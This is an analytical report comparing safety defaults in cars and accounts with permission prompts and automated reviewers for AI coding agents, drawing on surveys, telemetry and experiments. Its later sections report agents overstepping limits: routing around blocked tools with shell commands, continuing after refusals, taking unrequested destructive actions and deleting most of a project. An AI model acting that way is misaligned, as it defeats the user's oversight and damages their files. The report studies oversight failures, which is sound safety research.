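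Both corrections assume that the true effects of nudges are spread symmetrically around their average, which Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a symmetric spread with an average near zero would imply that researchers found a great many negative effects and didn't publish them. Another possibility is that most nudges help slightly, a few help a lot, and few results are missing. The published data can't show which explanation is right.

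The nudge studies are also a poor guide to defaults because they cover such different interventions. The largest effect in the collection comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when portions were bigger. For defaults, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues' checks suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing from their data, though they warn that such checks are less reliable when results vary this much.

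Defaults very probably change what people choose. But a designer can't predict from the average effect what a particular default will do in a new product, and almost none of this research involved a safeguard that keeps interrupting people after they accept it.

### Safeguards that switch themselves on

In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification for users who hadn't asked for it. These users then needed both their password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on their phone, to sign in. Google planned to turn it on for 150 million more users by the end of the year and to require two million YouTube creators to use it (*Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, 2021). *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that Google passed the 150 million target and that the number of compromised accounts among those users fell by 50%.

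According to 9to5Google (2022), Google was comparing the enrolled accounts with accounts that weren't enrolled, although the wording suggests a comparison of the same accounts before and after the change. Google decided which accounts to enrol, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully their owners chose passwords. The figure also combines people who received a new default with creators who had no choice, although the creators made up little more than 1% of the total. Kim doesn't say how many people switched the feature off again.

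Even if the true benefit was smaller, the change reached a very large number of people within months. A second step also works well as a default because it takes little effort and its purpose is obvious. Drivers may be less patient with a safeguard that tugs at the steering wheel.

In Europe, a driver who switches off lane-keeping often finds it on again the next time they start the car. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, explain that manufacturers design it this way to comply with safety regulations and keep high ratings from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. Nearly 45% of drivers say they have turned lane-keeping off, although a study cited in the paper linked it to a 19.1% lower crash rate, the largest reduction among the features examined.

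Resetting the feature on every trip makes it take more effort to avoid. If a driver makes 800 trips a year and needs five seconds to switch lane-keeping off, switching it off every time takes more than an hour a year. If the car remembered the setting, it would take five seconds in total. Drivers who mildly dislike the feature will probably leave it on. The reset also helps a driver who turned it off for a narrow road and would otherwise forget to turn it back on for the motorway.

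Drivers who strongly dislike lane-keeping may get into the habit of switching it off whenever they start the car. The 45% figure doesn't show how often this happens. To measure the benefit of the reset, researchers would need to compare how much of the time lane-keeping is on in cars of the same model with and without the reset.

### The car that wouldn't start

American regulators tried something much more forceful in the 1970s, when few people wore seat belts. From 1972, most new cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if anyone in the front was unbelted when the car set off. Drivers could permanently silence the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt, or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat.

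The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded by requiring an ignition interlock in new cars built from August 15, 1973, unless they had automatic protection such as air bags. The car would start only if the driver sat down and then fastened the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. Because the system checked the order of these actions, a belt already fastened behind the seat no longer satisfied it.

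NHTSA did little testing before the rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded by then, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock, about 50% in cars with only a reminder, and 23% in cars with neither. The difference between the interlock and the reminder wasn't significant. In both of those groups, a third of drivers said they would disconnect the system if the car were their own.

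Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, report telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. In 33% of cases somebody had disabled the seat belt interlock, and another 13% of drivers regularly or occasionally tricked it. Most of those who disabled it had unplugged the sensor in the seat. Others buckled the belt behind their backs or hooked it over the door handle.

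Drivers most often complained that the belts were inconvenient or uncomfortable, but some had more practical objections, such as wanting to start the engine to warm it up. About one driver in five also reported a fault in the interlock, and 9% said the car would not start even with the belt fastened. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the passenger seat's sensor could register a bag of groceries as a person.

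In the same survey, another 23% of drivers wanted to disable the interlock but hadn't, and 89% of them said they had never got around to it. So about a fifth of all drivers kept a device they didn't want because disabling it was a chore. More of them may have done it later, since the share of cars with a disabled interlock was 30% among people who had owned the car for up to six months and 40% among those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. Drivers who covered at least 20,000 miles a year, and so were more exposed to crashes, were also more likely to have a disabled interlock than those who drove under 10,000 (43% versus 28%).

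Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, report that observers found 76% of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wearing some kind of belt in February 1974, compared with 27% in 1973 cars. By June 1975 the figures had fallen to 43% and 20%. Some of the remaining difference probably came from better belts, because the 1974 cars combined the lap and shoulder belts in one piece.

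In October 1974, after many complaints, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also allowed drivers and dealers to remove existing interlocks. Cars built after February 1975 needed only a light and buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds. In a later test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with this short reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

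For a short time, manufacturers also sold cars in which they had disconnected the interlock but left a light and buzzer that continued until the driver fastened the belt. Westefeld and Phillips asked owners of 1975 cars which system their car had come with, whether it still worked and whether they wore a belt:

| System when the car was new | Owner reported it disabled | Driver reported wearing a belt |
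|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 36% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 20% | 70% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 4% | 33% |
| None | – | 24% |

The system that people disabled least did little to increase seat belt use, and the one they disabled most wasn't the most effective. The continuous reminder was hard to ignore, but it still let people move the car in the driveway without buckling up, and fewer people tried to disconnect it.

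The real differences are probably smaller than the table suggests, however. Drivers were not randomly assigned to a system, and only 326 had the continuous reminder. Among drivers whom observers also saw on the road, 65% of those with the continuous reminder were wearing a belt, compared with 50% with the interlock and 44% with the short reminder. The order is the same as in the table, but the interlock's lead over the short reminder is much smaller.

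The backlash therefore ended more than the interlock, because the eight-second limit also ruled out the reminder that seems to have worked best. Robertson, in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, found that two-thirds of drivers of 1976 cars wore no belt, with similar results for 1974 and 1975 models. As late as 1999, NHTSA rejected a petition for stronger reminders, saying it had no authority to require a longer sound. According to the Transportation Research Board, observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 as most states passed laws requiring their use.

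### How Claude Code's default changed

Coding agents have gone through a similar sequence much faster. Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file write and shell command. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it called that default "purposefully conservative" but said it prevented developers from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team customers.

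Five months later, on August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the extra computation that the reviewer uses, which removed one reason to switch auto mode off. It justified the new default with tests in which the reviewer blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did.

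In August, auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode the default for all of them the following month, but on October 22 it was still telling Enterprise administrators that they would get an email before auto mode became their organisation's default.

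The same October update announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says it used what it learned from testing Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published test results only for Claude Code. Those results may not carry over to apps where the agent does different work and the user may be less able to spot a mistake.

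OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice of modes. In Auto-review mode, an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, while Full Access is closer to Claude Code's bypass mode. Two products with the same modes can still provide very different levels of oversight if one defaults to a stricter mode.

### People who never open the settings, and people who do

The August change affected Claude Code users differently depending on what they had already chosen:

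| What the user had set before | What changed on August 14 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An automated reviewer took over from most prompts |
| Broad allow rules, but no default mode | The reviewer began checking commands that used to run unchecked |
| A default mode of their own | Nothing, though some users were asked once whether to switch |
| A default mode chosen by a Team administrator | Nothing |

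People who had never opened the settings saw a notice in the program, and their next session had an almost entirely different system of oversight. Those who had been reading each prompt carefully lost a check that worked for them, although they could switch back to manual approval. The change added a reviewer for those who had been pressing yes by reflex, and they lost very little.

Auto mode made settings stricter for some people who had loosened them. It suspends very broad allow rules, such as `python:*`, which covers any Python program, so that the commands go to the reviewer first. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

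The new default has the least effect on people who have deliberately removed the checks. When Anthropic announced the change, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode, and users who had saved that as their default could keep it. Claude Code could instead return everyone to auto mode at the start of each session, as European cars turn lane-keeping back on each time they start. That would restore the checks for people who had turned on bypass mode for one job and forgotten about it. But the developers who most wanted to avoid the reviewer could write a short script to switch modes for them, much as drivers in 1974 disabled the seat-belt interlock by pulling out a plug.

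A company's administrator can set the default mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off for everyone. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A central choice helps if the administrator has thought carefully about the risks, but a poor one affects everyone who leaves the setting alone.

People who don't change a default depend on the judgement of whoever set it, and a company that sells an agent has reason to want fewer interruptions as well as fewer accidents. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure,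 the systems that customers rely on, but a developer who never opens the settings will start that work in auto mode too.

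## How do people handle the approval prompts of AI agents?

People approve nearly everything a coding agent asks to do, and many change its settings so that it asks less often. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and by June 2026 about half of those who ran it from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. In surveys, many developers say they slow down when a request looks risky or unexpected, but many also admit they approve requests without looking closely.

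### How often do users say no?

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%, which means users went from refusing about one prompt in 14 to one in 33. They may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The two rates may also come from different groups of people, because those who switched to auto mode after March no longer saw most prompts.

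Users rejected a much larger share, 39%, of the plans that Claude Code proposes in plan mode before it starts work. A plan covers a whole task, so a developer sees far fewer plans than commands, and a plan usually contains more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and diffs give users the most information of any approval request, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some products, such as ChatGPT Actions, just ask whether to allow the action.

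The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention. A plan can be safe and still not be what the developer wanted, so someone who read everything with equal care would probably reject more plans than commands. But the 39% does show that users don't approve everything the agent proposes.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

A reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous or overreaching actions they block, depends on how many commands deserved a refusal, and approval logs don't record that. Suppose users refuse 3% of prompts and every refusal is justified. If 3% of commands deserved a refusal, users caught all of them; if 6% did, they caught half; and if 30% did, they caught a tenth. These catch rates are upper limits, because people also refuse harmless commands, for example when they change their minds about the task.

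An overall rate also hides differences between users. If half of them refused 6% of prompts and the other half refused none, the average would still be 3%.

Automated reviewers also approve nearly everything, even though they don't get tired or bored. OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and blocks network access, and it asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode, but the automated reviewer handled them instead and approved 713. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

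Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on requests that OpenAI employees had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This suggests that few of the employees' approvals were obvious mistakes. It doesn't show that the employees read the requests, because someone who approved every request without reading it would also agree with the reviewer most of the time.

Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked under their earlier arrangements.

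| Who decides | What they decide on | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users, March 2026 | Permission prompts | 7% |
| Claude Code users, August 2026 | Permission prompts | 3% |
| Claude Code users, August 2026 | Plans | 39% |
| OpenAI's automated reviewer | Requests to act outside the sandbox | 1% |
| Cursor's automated reviewer | Actions that allow rules and the sandbox don't cover | 4% |

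These rates aren't directly comparable, because each tool asks about different things. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared how six coding tools treat files by default when the agent uses the tool's own commands for reading and editing them:

| Tool | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
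| GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code | Asks | Blocks |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |

Claude Code and Cursor now start many users with an automated reviewer instead. But under the settings in the table, Copilot would prompt users to approve routine edits that Cursor would make without a prompt, so a Copilot user would probably approve a larger share of prompts than a Cursor user, even if both read them equally carefully.

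Researchers can learn more from an approval rate when they know which requests users should have refused, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Otherwise, they have to look for evidence of inattention in what people do to avoid prompts and what people say about them.

### Settings that reduce the number of prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

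Many of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python. It considers the two kinds practically equivalent, because an interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that permits almost anything. Otherwise, about a quarter of all users have such a rule.

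The security company UpGuard (2026) examined the rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had uploaded to public projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The table shows how many contained certain broad rules.

| What the rule allows without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `find`, which searches for files but can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
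| `curl`, which downloads from or uploads to any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push`, which sends changes to a shared copy of the project | 19.7% |
| Any Python program | 14.5% |
| Any JavaScript program, through Node.js | 14.4% |

Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rules, so developers used the settings almost entirely to remove checks, although the same file also lets them forbid the commands that worry them most.

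The sample isn't typical of all users. Developers normally keep these files out of shared projects, and those who publish them may be less careful or have less to protect. UpGuard also counted one file per project, so a developer with a broad rule in one project and narrow rules in four others would lower the percentages. That could partly explain why its figures for Python and Node.js are well below Anthropic's 43% for interpreter rules.

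Developers may not have chosen such broad rules deliberately. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which can allow a command with any arguments. A developer who has approved five downloads from one website may end up allowing downloads from anywhere.

According to Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" lasts only until the end of the session when it applies to file edits. A developer used to that might not realise that the same answer to a shell command creates a lasting rule.

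Some people click "always allow" just to get rid of the prompt. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they did this, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample was very small and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, but Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its checks turned off.

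Trębacz and colleagues attribute these rules to frustration with frequent prompts, and say that it also leads people to switch to Full Access, where the sandbox no longer restricts the agent. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic much the same about its engineers, who were moving towards bypassing permission checks altogether. Both accounts come from companies that were promoting automated reviewers at the time, and so had an interest in making prompts look bad. But the settings files show that the broad rules are common.

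### What developers say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some gave more than one answer, presumably because they treat different requests differently. On another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so some of the people who said this did not say they read requests carefully.

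Many respondents look for signs of danger rather than reading every word. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title. Most look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Most also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

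Looking closely only at requests that seem dangerous is a sensible way to save effort, as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. Zhong and colleagues give the counterexample of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A developer who looks closely only at deletions would approve it at once, even if the script deleted their files.

A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, reported reading nothing and shipping the result because it worked when tested.

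Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This is a problem for tools that learn from past decisions. If a developer approves 50 requests without reading them, such a tool may treat those approvals as a preference and approve the 51st automatically.

People who carefully check an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

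Reviewing code is a different task from approving actions. A developer can return to code later, test it or ask a colleague to look at it. An approval prompt interrupts the developer in the middle of something else and requires them to predict what a command will do. Some effects also never appear in the code, so the diff may look fine even if the agent has read a password and sent it to a website.

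The 61% is high partly because Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and counted anyone who often approved at least one of them without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. That justification is less convincing for the 21% who often approved access to sensitive files this way.

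Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems and so know of more. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

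Developers who gave agents more independence tended to check less closely when a prompt did appear, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. In an earlier survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 448 Microsoft developers said they would accept less autonomy from AI when they were responsible for the outcome. But in Wu and colleagues' data, the kind of work explained about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers granted in practice, while differences between developers explained 28%. Someone who supervises an agent loosely when it writes documentation will probably do the same when it works on security.

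Both surveys asked people to describe their own behaviour, and people probably make themselves sound more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their submissions, mostly because people had finished the questionnaire too quickly. They also didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer whose rules already covered all the harmless commands may have described a smaller and riskier set of prompts than a developer with no rules.

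### Less oversight, or a move to monitoring?

A developer who turns off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code records to examine how people's supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

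Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another interpretation is that experienced users oversee the agent less, because interrupting one turn in 11 doesn't make up for the missing approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, and most turns probably give the user no reason to interrupt.

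The rise in interruptions could be a side effect of using automatic approval more, since users without prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command they could otherwise have refused. But the shift from 20% to 40% automatic approval could explain the whole rise from 5% to 9% of turns only if users, regardless of experience, interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. That gap is possible, but it is so wide that experienced users probably also interrupt more within each kind of session. They may be watching more closely or giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

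The comparison is also between different groups of people. Those who gave up on Claude Code early never reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group includes only people who liked it enough to keep going, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may just be from people discovering the setting.

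Other evidence suggests that many developers do watch their agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. *SWE-chat* (2026), a Stanford University collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, found that users push back in half of all turns. This measure is much broader than Anthropic's because it includes corrections and failure reports as well as interruptions. Much of the pushback comes after the agent has acted. The sessions come from open-source developers who share their work publicly and may take more care than most.

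But long tasks seem to get less supervision. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40.2% of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

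*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used Claude Code telemetry from client companies and found that people were involved for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of shorter turns. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because the analysis ends a turn when the user types something, so a turn can become very long only if nobody steps in. The telemetry also records typing but not watching, so a developer who watched the screen attentively for an hour would count as uninvolved.

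Whether monitoring can replace approval also depends on what people are watching for. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a harmful action wasn't among the five most common reasons. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). About a third said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

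Harmful actions are rarer than misunderstandings, so we would expect people to interrupt agents less often for them even if they watched for both. But monitoring is also poorly suited to catching harmful actions. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program has several minutes to stop it and loses little by being slow, whereas a command that deletes a folder may finish before the developer has read it. Experienced users therefore seem to have kept control of the direction of the work while giving up much of their control over individual actions.

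### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub pages where users report problems with software. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. Claude Code was involved in 97 of the 290 reports, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32 and Copilot in 28.

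Failures of user review contributed to the harm in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Mistakes by the model contributed in 168 reports, and failures of the tool's other safeguards in 218. The counts overlap because harm usually took more than one failure.

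An example from Codex shows how uninformative a prompt can be. A user asked it to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex asked permission to run a short script, crowded onto a couple of lines, that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Choosing it to get past this prompt would also have made it easier for Codex to change other files later.

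Even a careful refusal may not stop the agent. In 77 reports, agents used shell commands to get around limits on their built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool deleted it with `rm` instead. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or worked around the refusal.

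Like accident investigations, the reports can't show how often things go wrong. They also can't show how much more dangerous it is to work without prompts. Automatic approval played a part in about 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures isn't good evidence that bypass mode adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 tools over two years and many describe weaknesses rather than accidents. Developers may also save bypass mode for projects where there is little to lose.

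The reports are more useful for judging whether people can rely on noticing a problem and then fixing it. Among reports that made clear when the user found out, 83% said the user noticed immediately. But among those that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

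## How many dangerous agent actions do human reviewers catch?

Approval logs don't show what reviewers miss, so researchers have begun planting bad actions and counting how many of them reviewers block. In one experiment, paid testers working with a coding agent blocked 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. In another, people supervising an everyday assistant blocked 59.6% of actions that went beyond what they had asked for. The two experiments differed in almost everything that affects attention, so neither figure describes human review in general.

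### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. The researchers had changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Chance could plausibly move that percentage by about two points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

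Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

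Fatigue during the session also explains little of the overall result. If everyone had done as well as the early group, they would still have missed 83% of the commands, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would not have helped much. The testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or may not have recognised the danger.

The testers may also have had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs, and one who assumed that nobody could do damage in a test environment might reasonably have approved anything. Other features of the study should have made the command easier to catch. People tend to be more careful when someone is evaluating them, and the planted command probably had little to do with the task, whereas an agent's real mistakes are usually related to its task.

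It isn't clear how much the testers knew about shell commands. The article calls them "paid professional testers", but Anthropic's chart caption calls them "paid developers". Anthropic gives no examples of the dangerous commands and doesn't report how often testers refused harmless ones. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in real work, so the testers were probably responding to the danger at least some of the time. A few of the 143 may still have refused for another reason.

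Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells the automated reviewer that did better, and it published the figures in the announcement that made this reviewer the default. No independent group has yet repeated the experiment.

Anthropic's data from real work are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something the user hadn't explicitly requested that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. This suggests that people do let damaging actions through when their own work is at risk, although an allow rule may have let some of those actions run without a prompt. The data don't give a catch rate, because Anthropic didn't count the harmful actions that users refused.

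### Seven overreaching actions in a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who don't work in software supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

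One group of 34 people approved or denied each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could mostly tell the two apart. They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

Another group of 35 set rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant then followed those rules through the same day. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, the gap between the groups was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32.

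The rules did little to prevent overreach because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules prompted participants to approve or deny the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those (67%), compared with 40% in the group that wrote no rules.

| Overreach action | Approved by people with no rules | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
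|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The last column partly reflects which people saw the prompt. People who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompt about private messages, so those who did see one were probably more permissive. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because the 40% includes everything their "never" rules blocked.

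Yan's data don't show why people approved more after writing rules. Participants may have felt that the rules already protected them and that a prompt meant the rules were working. Every group reported feeling in control, including the one that blocked the least. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

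A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones. Only ten of the 35 chose it, while 23 chose "ask". That was reasonable for someone who didn't know what would come up, but it meant deciding when prompted, and people often said yes to prompts. Before the task, participants had also answered questions about what an assistant should do. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example was later asked to approve the same kind of action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

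Some approvals weren't mistakes, because Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't call for as overreach, even if the user might have welcomed it. Most people seem to have been happy for the assistant to confirm their flight, and some may also have wanted the insurance. Excluding the flight confirmation, the group that decided on every action blocked 68% of the overreach.

### Why the catch rates differ

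| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt described | A command | An action in everyday words |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising the assistant |
| Harm if the action were real | Serious | Mostly minor |
| Actual consequences | None | None |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% |

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which probably explains part of the gap. But in laboratory searches where only 1–2% of pictures contained a target, people missed about 30% of the targets, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The testers also did badly early in their sessions, before a long run of harmless prompts could have made them less attentive.

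For a third group in Yan's study (44 people), a model let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten to the person. Overreach made up 70% of the actions this group reviewed, compared with 39% for people who decided on every action, yet this group blocked a slightly smaller share of it (53.9%). Making bad actions more common didn't help in this range. Overreach would be far rarer in real use, though, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when one action in 1,000 is bad.

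The wording of the prompts probably mattered more. Anybody can understand "Read your private messages", but a shell command that does the same thing may mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the program it calls. Even an experienced developer has to work out what a command will do before deciding whether to allow it.

Yan's participants also had no other task. The instructions told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant" and to answer carefully. They had already thought about almost the same actions a few minutes earlier, because five of the eight questions they answered first described an assistant doing something the user hadn't requested, including reading private messages and buying an optional pass. Anthropic's testers were working on code and were given no such hint.

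The consequences of refusing may have differed too. When a participant in Yan's study pressed "Deny", the simulated day continued. A tester who refused a command might have expected the agent to stop and leave the coding task unfinished.

People have more reason to refuse a destructive command than a $12 insurance policy, so the difference in seriousness should have narrowed the gap between the two studies. The gap might have been wider if both had used equally harmful actions.

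Developers at work more closely resemble Anthropic's testers, except that their own files are at risk. Yan's result is more relevant to consumer assistants that describe their actions in everyday words. But users of those assistants will usually be busy with something else and will rarely see seven bad actions in a day.

### What a direct test would need

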